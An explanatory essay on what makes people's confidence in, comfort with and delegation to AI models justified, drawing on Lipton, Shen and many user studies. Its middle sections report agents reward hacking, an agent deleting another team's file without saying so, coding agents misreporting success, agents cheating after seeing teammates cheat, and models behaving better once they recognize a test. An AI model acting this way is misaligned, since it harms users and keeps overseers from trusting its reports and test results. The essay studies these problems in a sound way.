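Suppose, for example, that 10% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma do, because hospitals send them straight to intensive care. Without that care, 20% of asthma patients would die. A model trained on the hospitals' records will predict a 5% risk for asthma patients, and its prediction will match the held-out records, since they come from the same hospitals. The figure becomes wrong only when a hospital uses it to decide who can go home. Training a more accurate model on these records wouldn't help, because it would learn the same 5% more precisely.

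Lipton gives other cases where a model that scores well on a test can do badly in use. Shoppers' tastes change from day to day, so a model that recommends products can go out of date. Some people also try to fool models. Image classifiers that did well on ordinary test pictures got pictures wrong after researchers altered them too slightly for anyone to see.

### Accurate at what

A model can also predict its data accurately and still be wrong about what people want it to predict. In Lipton's example of crime forecasting, the forecasts are meant to tell police where crime will happen, but the available data show where police recorded it. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offenses a year, and police record 60 in the district they patrol heavily and 30 in the other. A model trained on these records forecasts 60 and 30. If police keep patrolling according to the forecast, next year's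 records will show 60 and 30 again. The forecast will match the records exactly, even though each district still had 100 offenses.

This is worse than the pneumonia case in one respect, because the police would see their forecasts come true and so couldn't detect the mistake by checking accuracy. A hospital that acted on the pneumonia model would see more asthma patients die than predicted, so the mistake would eventually show up in the model's accuracy.

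AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks in many steps, are a current example. They sometimes pass the check on a task without doing what the check was meant to test, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs with cheating for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

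In one of the runs Faisal describes, someone asked an agent to free up space in a file store shared by several programming teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A test that measured only free space would have counted this as a success.

Cheating can greatly inflate a model's headline score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked how 22 models had passed a set of cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time when passes that involved cheating, for instance looking up published solutions, were excluded. Anyone who took the overall pass rate as a measure of skill would have overestimated the models' skill by more than half.

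Users can't always rely on a coding agent to tell them whether it succeeded. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, though it had deleted a test it couldn't convert.

### Accurate on average or in this case

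Even with the right data and the right aim, a model's average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy for some groups. If a model is right for 68% of patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and for 98% of all other patients, its overall accuracy is 95%. That figure is of little use to a patient in the smaller group, and the model's developers may not know that the group exists.

The claim that an accurate enough model deserves confidence is either false or leaves open whether interpretability is useful. It is false if "accurate enough" just means a high score on held-out test data. Someone could instead define the phrase as doing well on the right data, at the right task, for every group that matters, which makes the claim nearly true by definition. But a held-out test score is then not enough to show that a model is accurate enough, and anything that helps to show it is useful,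 including examining how the model works inside.

### Confidence as a probability

A better defense would let people state exactly what they want from a model, then ask what evidence they need. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, does this by turning the idea of a contract into something a computer could check. A contract has three parts:

- the inputs that the model will face, such as head scans from one hospital;
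- one or more tasks, each of which scores the model's behavior, such as the share of bleeds it finds;
- a rule that turns the scores into success or failure, such as finding at least 90% of bleeds.

A person's trust in the model is then

*P(the model succeeds on the contract | B)*

which is the probability of success given B, the evidence the person has about the model's behavior. Shen calls this a trustworthiness score. It is really a measure of confidence, because it depends on what the person knows. Two radiologists who have seen different test results can reasonably give the same software different scores, but the software will either meet the contract or not.

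Under this framework, people can judge the crime-forecasting model on each contract separately, without deciding whether it is trustworthy in general. The model does well on a contract about recorded offenses and badly on one about actual offenses, and it may fail a third about treating neighborhoods fairly.

Shen uses the term *behavior certificate* for a piece of evidence paired with a conclusion about what the model will do. For example, if a classifier recognizes an image but gets it wrong when the image is rotated, the classifier will probably get other rotated images wrong too. Some certificates come from running the model and others from how its developers designed and trained it.

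Shen suggests grading certificates from 1 to 5 for correctness, relevance to the contract, and ease of understanding. A mathematical proof about a model might get a 5 for correctness but only a 1 or 2 for relevance. Early medical models often had the opposite problem, because developers tested them on patients from one hospital and concluded that they would work at another, which the evidence didn't support.

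The best evidence comes from testing the model on the task the contract specifies, which Shen calls estimation. If the software finds 480 of 500 bleeds in a random sample of the hospital's own scans, its true rate is probably within two percentage points of 96%, above the 90% the contract requires. If it finds 48 of 50, the margin is more than five points, so the evidence that it meets the requirement is much weaker. When samples from the hospital are unavailable or the task isn't clearly defined, people have to infer how the model will do from its behavior elsewhere.

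### Whether running the model is enough

Shen uses this framework to argue that being able to run the model is both necessary and sufficient for trust, while interpretability is neither. The argument compares four levels of access. At the first, people don't know the model exists. At the second, they know about it but can run it only in a limited way. At the third, they can run it as often as they like on any input, but can't see how it works. At the fourth, they can also see how it works.

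Contracts concern which outputs the model gives for which inputs, so someone who can run the model on any input can gather evidence about any contract. That access is enough to evaluate the model, so interpretability isn't necessary. Shen points to black boxes that people already trust. Doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first but gradually stop.

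Shen argues that interpretability isn't sufficient by imagining people who can read a model but can't run it. Reading might be enough for a very simple model, but programmers don't rely on it alone once a program gets complicated. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users about a piece of code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". Similarly, in medicine, a convincing theory of why a drug should work doesn't replace a clinical trial.

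Shen makes several concessions, and they matter a good deal:

- Running the model is enough in principle, but gathering the evidence may take enormous effort.
- Some aims, such as following ethical principles, are hard to write as a function that a computer can score. Shen thinks people should keep trying.
- Understanding a model can reveal how it will behave with little or no test data.
- It can help when people don't yet know exactly what they want. Someone might see that a model is unfair before working out which definition of fairness it violates.
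- It is especially good at exposing faults. If an image classifier identifies chocolate sauce by looking for spoons, it will probably miss chocolate sauce without a spoon.

The last of these fits the pneumonia model well. Neither running the model on any record nor reading it would show a hospital what actually happens to asthma patients who go without intensive care. But a doctor who could read it would see that asthma lowered the predicted risk, find this odd, and ask why. The hospital could also discover the lower prediction by entering the same patient with and without asthma, if someone thought to try it.

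Shen seems right that interpretability isn't strictly necessary for confidence in a model. But people who can see inside a model may still often find its faults sooner and with less data.

Shen's claim that running the model is necessary also needs a qualification. Someone has to have run the model, but not necessarily the person who trusts it. For example, a radiologist can have good grounds for confidence in the software after reading an independent trial of it.

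Shen argues that interpretability also has drawbacks. A post-hoc explanation may misrepresent the model, so the user must also decide whether to trust the explanation. And if a black box meets a contract more reliably than a transparent model does, the black box is more trustworthy on that contract.

### Models that can recognize a test

Shen treats a model as a fixed function without memory. Given the same input, it produces the same output whenever and wherever it runs, so people can learn about it by running it repeatedly. This works well for software that reads one scan at a time. An agent's input is much larger because it includes its instructions, the files it has opened and any messages from other agents. A tester can't easily reproduce all of this in advance.

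*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so when the teammate's cheat had succeeded. Someone who tested these agents only on their own would have been far too confident that they wouldn't cheat in a team.

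A harder problem arises when a model can tell that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested agents in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measured agents' behavior. With the same line, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

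If the result holds up, a clean test record is much less informative. Suppose a model would cheat in 34% of real tasks, and a tester runs it 20 times. If it behaves the same way in the test, the chance of seeing no cheating is about 1 in 4,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence that the model cheats in fewer than 34% of real tasks. If it recognizes the test and cheats only 7% of the time, the chance is nearly 1 in 4. In Shen's terms, the evidence B would then hardly change the probability that the model will keep its contract.

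Collecting more test cases usually helps when tests differ from real use, but not if the model can recognize the new cases as tests too.

Anthropic has tried to measure evaluation awareness in its models by having an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its automated audits, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the investigator found evidence that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which people would need to know to adjust their confidence.

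Developers can also monitor models after release, usually by having a second AI system review an agent's actions and written reasoning. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models.

Interpretability may therefore help people judge whether a test result will carry over to real use, a role that Lipton's conditional leaves out. Shen could fairly reply that peralice found the problem just by changing the prompt, without looking inside the model. But that method works only for cues that a tester can add or remove, and a model might recognize tests by other signs.

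### How people form this confidence

In the conditional, an accurate model is "demonstrably" trustworthy, but most users never see the full evidence. They may see the developer's accuracy figure and a few of the model's outputs. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments on how each of these affects users' trust.

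In the first experiment, 1,994 people recruited online predicted the results of 40 real speed dates. For each date, they read about a participant and guessed whether the participant would want to see the other person again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some people had no information about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of participants. After 20 dates, everyone learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. The model's predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference between the groups came from the accuracy figure.

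People followed the model more when its stated accuracy was higher. Before the feedback, stated accuracy accounted for 3.6% of the variation in how often people's final answers matched the model's (an effect size, η², of 0.036), 6.1% in how often they switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it, and 4.9% in how much they said they trusted it. After the feedback, these fell to 0.7%, 1.4% and 0.8%. The effects were still statistically significant, but very small.

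Before the feedback, people who read that the model was 60% or 70% accurate followed it about as much as those who read no accuracy figure, while people who read 90% or 95% followed it more. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

The second experiment, with 757 people, varied the accuracy that participants observed. They were told the model was 60% or 90% accurate, then saw it get either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. The stated accuracy still affected how often people agreed with the model afterwards if they had seen it get every date right (p = 0.0004), but had no detectable effect if they had seen it get 55% right (p = 0.51).

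In the third experiment, 1,042 people saw a model with a stated accuracy of 50% or 90% get 55%, 80% or 100% of its first 20 predictions right. The last 20 predictions were the same for everyone. People followed the model more if it had done better earlier, whatever its stated accuracy. This time the stated accuracy also mattered when the model had got only 55% right, perhaps because 50% and 90% are further apart than the figures in the second experiment.

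People may be wrong to give so much weight to 20 cases. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 about 13% of the time by chance. The stated figures in the first experiment came from tests on 500 speed daters, which is much better evidence if those people resemble the ones in the task. If they don't, a small sample from the task itself may be more useful. Yin and colleagues make a similar point, and recommend that designers tell users how uncertain a score is when it is based on a few cases.

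People also seemed to judge the model against themselves. In the first experiment, people in every group agreed with the model more after the feedback, even those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then learned that it had scored 80%. Only 3.4% of people had done at least as well as the model, so most had just learned that it was better than they were. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and it didn't fit one group in the second experiment. People who had read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55% did not clearly follow it more, even when they had done worse than it.

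People's confidence in a model can also change while its accuracy stays the same. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review a system that drew boxes around objects in images. Those who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate than did those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Everyone thought the system got worse over time, though its accuracy didn't change.

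In a second task, people adjusted lists of the words that best indicated a text's topic, a partly subjective choice. Making corrections had no such effect, and people thought the system improved over time, though again it hadn't. Perhaps fixing clear mistakes makes people notice them more.

### Confidence in a single output

An accuracy figure doesn't show which of a model's outputs are wrong. Many models can also give each output a confidence score, which is the model's estimate of the probability that the output is right. These scores are useful if they are calibrated, meaning that outputs scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. However, they often aren't calibrated.

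In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) added these scores to the speed-dating task. Each of the 1,224 participants saw a model with low scores (0.5 to 0.8) or high scores (0.8 to 1), a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, and an observed accuracy of 55% or 95% on the first 20 dates. After each date, participants also estimated the chance that the model was right.

The table gives the effects on the last 20 dates, after people had learned the model's score on the first 20. Effects are in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

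| | Estimated chance that the model is right | Agreeing with the model | Switching to its answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence scores | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Higher stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Higher observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

So high scores made people think the model was more likely to be right, but didn't lead them to follow it more or say they trusted it more. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may follow a model only once they think its chance of being right has passed some threshold, which a modest increase might not reach. People may also have just copied the score or anchored on it, since their own estimate was also a number between 0 and 1. If so, the 0.56 may be a poor measure of what they believed.

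People may also have had good reason to ignore the scores. Of the experiment's four models, only the neural network had scores that were clearly related to whether its predictions were right (a correlation of 0.64 across the 40 dates). The correlations for the other three were between 0.18 and 0.28 and could have been due to chance.

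## Comfort with a model one understands

People can be confident that a model is right and still feel uneasy about using it, much as some passengers know that flying is safe and still dread it. Comfort with a model comes from understanding it or believing one does.

Comfort with a model is a feeling, not a prediction, so events can't prove it wrong as they can with confidence. But comfort depends on the belief that one understands the model, and that belief can be false.

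### Understanding, feeling that one understands, and being at ease

Understanding a model is an ability. Researchers usually test it by asking people what the model will output for a new input. The feeling of understanding is a belief people have about themselves, which researchers measure with ratings. Ease is an emotional response to the model. People often treat these as one thing, but there seem to be cases of all eight combinations:

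| Understands the model | Feels they understand it | At ease | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A clerk can apply a three-rule model by hand and is happy to work with it. |
| Yes | Yes | No | A law student reads the rules of a bail model, sees that they use race, and objects. |
| Yes | No | Yes | After years of use, someone can predict what a spam filter will catch. They say they have no idea how it works, but they are used to it. |
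| Yes | No | No | A trainee predicts a loan model's outputs correctly but thinks this is luck, and dislikes using the model. |
| No | Yes | Yes | A user reads an explanation with no information in it, thinks the app now makes sense, and relaxes. |
| No | Yes | No | An applicant reads an inaccurate explanation that mentions race and is alarmed, though the model doesn't use race. |
| No | No | Yes | A patient doesn't know how their pacemaker works and has stopped thinking about it. |
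| No | No | No | A radiologist can't tell why the software marked a spot, and this bothers her. |

Comfort here means ease that comes from understanding a model, or from feeling that one understands it. People who are at ease with a spam filter or a pacemaker out of habit don't have this kind of comfort, so making either one more interpretable might not affect how at ease they are.

### When the feeling exceeds the understanding

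People tend to overrate how well they understand complicated things, a tendency the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that people rated their own knowledge lower after trying to explain how a device or natural phenomenon works.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of a model. Participants played private lenders on a website where a model estimated each borrower's risk of missing a payment. The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees and was too complicated to follow by hand.

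The explanations were colors in a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests. Each color showed how far one fact about the borrower moved the risk estimate up or down from the average of 32%. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points.

Forty people took part with a researcher on a video call, and 107 took part online on their own. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages, with these averages:

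| Stage | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of their understanding | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions about what the model would predict. People answered 2.85 correctly on average with a researcher present and 2.66 online. Guessing would have given 1.86, so they had learned only a little. 63% of the people with a researcher and 72% of those online lowered their ratings between exploring the explanations and seeing their results.

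Online participants ended with a lower average rating than they had given before seeing any explanations. Writing an account of the model and taking the test barely changed their ratings, which fell only when they saw the right answers. Users of a real lending site wouldn't normally get such a test, so they might never discover how little they understood.

The study can't show how much the explanations improved real understanding, because nobody took the test without them. The test may also have been too strict. Most questions asked participants to choose the 20-point range that contained the predicted risk, and someone could know which facts matter most and still choose the wrong range.

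Explanations that really are easy to understand can also mislead. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people best understood what an explanation stated when they found it easy, but they also drew more false conclusions about what it left out.

### Explanations with nothing in them

If the feeling of understanding is enough for comfort, even an explanation with no content might make people comfortable. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copy machine. When the researcher had only a few copies to make, 60% agreed if given no reason and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93% agreed.

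*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) compared real explanations with placebos in a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, such as how the app would use her age, weight and height to work out her calorie needs. The other ten saw placebos, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

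| Number of people out of ten | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad for lunch | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups are very small, and Eiband and colleagues describe the results without testing them statistically. If explanations had no effect on lunch choices, and four of the 20 people in two groups chose salad, all four would still be in the same group about 9% of the time.

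The placebos also had some content. One included the claim that the recommended meal, a salad, would give the "best result" because the algorithm had calculated it. That is a poor reason, but it may have influenced people's choices, since the four who chose salad in the placebo group said they wanted the best result for the mother. Such claims are less likely to explain the ratings of understanding, because none of the placebos described how the algorithm worked.

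Other studies suggest that bad explanations don't always reassure people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's advice when it came with plausible but bogus explanations than when it came with none.

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in an experiment that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Perhaps an empty explanation increases trust only while people have no reason to examine it. They have less reason to do so when choosing a lunch than when judging a song they already have an opinion about.

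Control settings can have a similar effect. *The Illusion of Control* (2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had such settings, whether or not they worked.

### What people do with a model they understand

Real understanding may not help people as much as they expect either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, and recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the same predictions for all but one of them.

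The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own price estimate. People who could see the two-feature model guessed its predictions best (p < 0.001). This isn't surprising, because that model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount.

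These people also said they were slightly more confident (0.25 points on a five-point scale) that their model was right than people with the hidden eight-feature model did. But their own estimates were no closer to their model's predictions than the other group's were (p = 0.5). On ordinary apartments, people with any model did better than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying the model's predictions.

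Participants then saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's prediction, making it far too high. People who could see the model's weight on bathrooms stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), even though seeing the weight might have helped them notice the problem.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused participants. The main results were the same, but the small difference in stated confidence was no longer significant (p = 0.3).

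In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned about the model, then revised their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate

*weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|*

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, so their weight of advice is 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same for the two-feature model with visible weights as for the eight-feature model with hidden weights. This time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes.

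Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment, and that making their own estimates first had helped them notice its odd layout. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, half of whom saw a red message pointing out any unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model on two strange apartments (p < 0.001 for both). The message helped people correct the model, and among those who saw it, visible weights made no significant difference (p = 0.996 and p = 0.10).

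So the harm seems to come from showing people too much at once, and a simple warning largely removes it. The participants were laypeople working on a single task with linear models, and experts might do better. The experiments also included no question about whether participants felt at ease, so they are better evidence of how useful understanding is than of how comfortable it makes people.

Understanding the model did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who could see from its weights that it overvalued bathrooms and used this to design apartments it would misprice. But they were looking for faults, while the participants were trying to price apartments. The researchers suggest hiding a model's workings until a user asks for them.

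### Whether comfort is worth having

Comfort is good in itself, as when it spares a hospital patient some worry, but this would hardly justify choosing a less accurate model. A stronger argument for comfort is that people who feel they understand a decision are better able to contest it, accept it or take responsibility for it.

Contesting a decision requires an accurate explanation. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant because of their postcode, but the explanation given is their income. The applicant might feel they understand the decision and spend weeks collecting payslips that make no difference. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* calls it an open question how anyone could prove that an explanation is correct and not "merely appeasing".

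The same applies to taking responsibility for a model's output. Comfort might persuade a reluctant radiologist to sign off on an AI's reading, but it wouldn't help her recognize the readings she shouldn't sign, which requires some accurate knowledge of when the model fails.

Feeling that they understand a model may be enough to make people accept it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that people may be more willing to adopt simple models because they find them appealing. Since every model in their experiments improved people's estimates of ordinary apartments, an appealing model that people use could be better than an equally good one that they refuse. But comfort could lead people to accept a bad model just as easily.

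Lipton warns against post-hoc explanations designed to placate people. Developers who optimize explanations for what users like may end up with "misleading but plausible explanations", whether they mean to or not. For example, a company might try several kinds of explanation and keep the one customers like best. If customers prefer explanations that list the factors they think should matter, the company will tend to choose those, even if the model ignores the factors listed. Lipton compares this to college admissions and hiring, where people have justified decisions by citing virtues like leadership or originality when the real reason was race or gender.

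Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, produced such explanations on purpose. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to decide whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most wanted it to use past jail time and missed court dates, and to leave out race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model from readable rules that did the opposite. It correctly classified 83% of the defendants in a held-out test.

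They also built three explanations, each a simpler set of rules that imitated the model. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions past jail time and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
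| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 70% |
| An explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

All three explanations gave the same answer as the model for at least 97% of held-out defendants, so they were excellent by the usual measure, fidelity. They illustrate Rudin's point that an explanation can match a model while using different inputs. In the extreme case, suppose two measurements, A and B, are always equal. If a model calls people risky when A is above zero, an explanation that applies the same rule to B will have perfect fidelity but be wrong about what the model uses.

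Each group had only about ten students, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The students were asked about deploying the model, which is closer to willingness to delegate than to comfort. Still, those who saw the real rules used what they learned to reject the model.

A warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, didn't prevent the effect. Letting people explore the model may work better. When six other students could ask for different explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, only one trusted the model.

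### Written reasoning from language models

Language models can produce a fluent explanation of almost anything, which makes it easier to placate people by accident. Many also write out a reasoning trace, a series of steps before the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the information the model relied on, from whether it is valid, meaning that the reasoning is correct. A model could faithfully record a bad argument, or write a good argument that played no part in producing its answer.

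Reasoning traces affect models' answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), three models normally included an expected item in over 99% of their responses. After researchers inserted hints into the traces, that rate fell by 73 to 92 percentage points.

But a trace can help a model without making sense as an argument. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models to solve grade-school math problems using traces with some of the text randomly shuffled. These models were nearly as accurate as one trained on clean traces, though none of the traces they wrote passed verification.

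Readers can't assume that the steps in a model's reasoning trace influence the answer in the way they appear to. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) measured which steps in a trace affected later ones, then asked people to identify them. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether written reasoning persuades people anyway. They gave 125 high school graduates eight hard math, physics and chemistry problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Each person saw the answers either alone or with one kind of text. The kinds of text included one-sided and two-sided explanations, which came from a different model, DeepSeek V3.

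| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Said it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | Not asked |
| R1's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Reasons why the answer is correct | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Reasons for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

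The last column clearly shows people feeling that they understood the AI's reasoning when they did not. DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations from just the problem and the answer, so any match with R1's actual reasoning was a coincidence. Yet people said they understood how the AI had reached its answer more often after reading these explanations than after reading R1's own trace, perhaps because raw traces are long and rambling.

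The evidence that the texts made people accept wrong answers is weaker. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. But people who saw the trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no trace or explanation, and accepted more right ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, which is only four of the 100 judgments made by 25 people who each saw four wrong answers.

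People accepted 86.7% of answers when they said the reasoning trace had helped them understand, and 35.6% when they said it hadn't. The feeling of understanding may have persuaded them, or people who already believed an answer may have judged its reasoning more generously.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from moral questions. In the study, 800 people each read a model's reasoning about whether the behavior in an illustrated scenario was acceptable. Some of the reasoning contained deliberate errors. People reported an error in 69.0% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66.3% where it made up a detail, but only 39.4% where it left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of cases where there were none.

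People's trust in the system depended mostly on whether they agreed with its verdict (a correlation of 0.82). A confident tone made them less likely to notice errors but had no clear effect on their reported trust. Park and colleagues tested flawed reasoning, not unfaithful reasoning. But a trace that leaves out the real reason for an answer contains an omission, and readers noticed omissions least.

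Showing people the evidence behind a model's answers can also make them less comfortable with it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that answers questions about research papers and links each claim to its evidence. People said they trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one (p = 0.015), but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly (p = 0.31).

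## Willingness to let the model decide

Someone can expect a model to be right, feel comfortable with it, and still want to check every answer. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton judges whether it is reasonable to stop checking by which cases the model gets wrong. If it makes mistakes only where people do too, there is "no expected cost of relinquishing control". If it makes mistakes on cases that people get right, there "may always be an advantage to maintaining human supervision". Two models with the same accuracy may therefore warrant different amounts of supervision.

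This test doesn't require looking inside the model. A hospital would need some scans with known diagnoses, plus the model's and a radiologist's readings of each scan.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a radiologist decides whether each of 1,000 scans shows a bleed, and gets 100 wrong. Models A and B each get 80 wrong. All of A's errors are on scans the radiologist also got wrong, while all of B's are on scans she got right.

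| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 80 | 0 |
| Only the radiologist wrong | 20 | 100 |
| Only the model wrong | 0 | 80 |
| Both right | 900 | 820 |
| Errors if the model decides alone | 80 | 80 |
| Fewest possible errors with supervision | 80 | 0 |

There are only two possible answers, so when the radiologist and the model are both wrong, their answers match and she has no reason to look again. She can improve on the model only when their answers differ.

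She and model A disagree on 20 scans, and A is right about all of them. Her supervision therefore can't reduce the number of errors, and she adds one each time she overrules A.

She and model B disagree on 180 scans. B is right on 100 of these and she is right on 80, so B makes 80 errors if it decides alone. If she settles the disagreements, she does better than B only if she gets more than 100 right, or about 56%. A reviewer who guesses will make about 90 errors, which is worse than letting B decide.

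Sticking to her first reading is even worse, because it was right in only 80 of the 180 cases (44%). To be a useful supervisor, she has to change her mind in the right cases.

More generally, let *H* be the number of cases that only the person gets wrong and *M* the number that only the model gets wrong. Supervision reduces errors if the share of disagreements that the person settles correctly is greater than

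*H ÷ (H + M)*

For model A this is 20 ÷ 20, or 100%, which nobody can exceed. Most real models will fall between A and B. If a model made 80 errors and shared 60 of them with the radiologist, she would have to settle 67% of their disagreements correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about eight, and she would need 56%, about the same as with B.

Model A is safe to use unsupervised for the same reason that it is a poor adviser. A radiologist working with A will make at least 80 errors, but with B she could in principle make none. A hospital that wants to automate the process might therefore choose A, while one that wants to help its radiologists might choose B.

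### What the test leaves out

Lipton's test weights all errors equally. Suppose B's 80 errors are all missed bleeds, the radiologist's 100 errors are all false alarms, and a missed bleed does five times as much harm as a false alarm. Without supervision, B does 80 × 5 = 400 units of harm. If the radiologist overrules B in every disagreement, there are more errors but only 100 units of harm. Supervision is worth having here even though she settles most disagreements wrongly.

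If there are more than two possible answers, the verdict on model A can also change when some errors do more harm than others. The radiologist might mistake a bleed for a tumor and order more tests, while the model labels the same scan normal and the patient goes home. Both are wrong, but the radiologist's mistake is less harmful to the patient.

Checking also takes time. To find the disagreements, the radiologist has to read all 1,000 scans, which would take about 83 hours at five minutes each. If she settled every disagreement with B correctly, she would prevent 80 errors, or about one per hour of reading. If she settled 60% correctly, she would prevent only eight, or fewer than one every ten hours. That might still be worthwhile for head scans, but hardly for a spam filter.

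The test also leaves out whether people can tell when the model is wrong. The example assumes that the radiologist reads each scan before she sees the model's answer. If she sees the answer first, she may never form her own view, and she will accept some of B's mistakes on scans she would have read correctly by herself.

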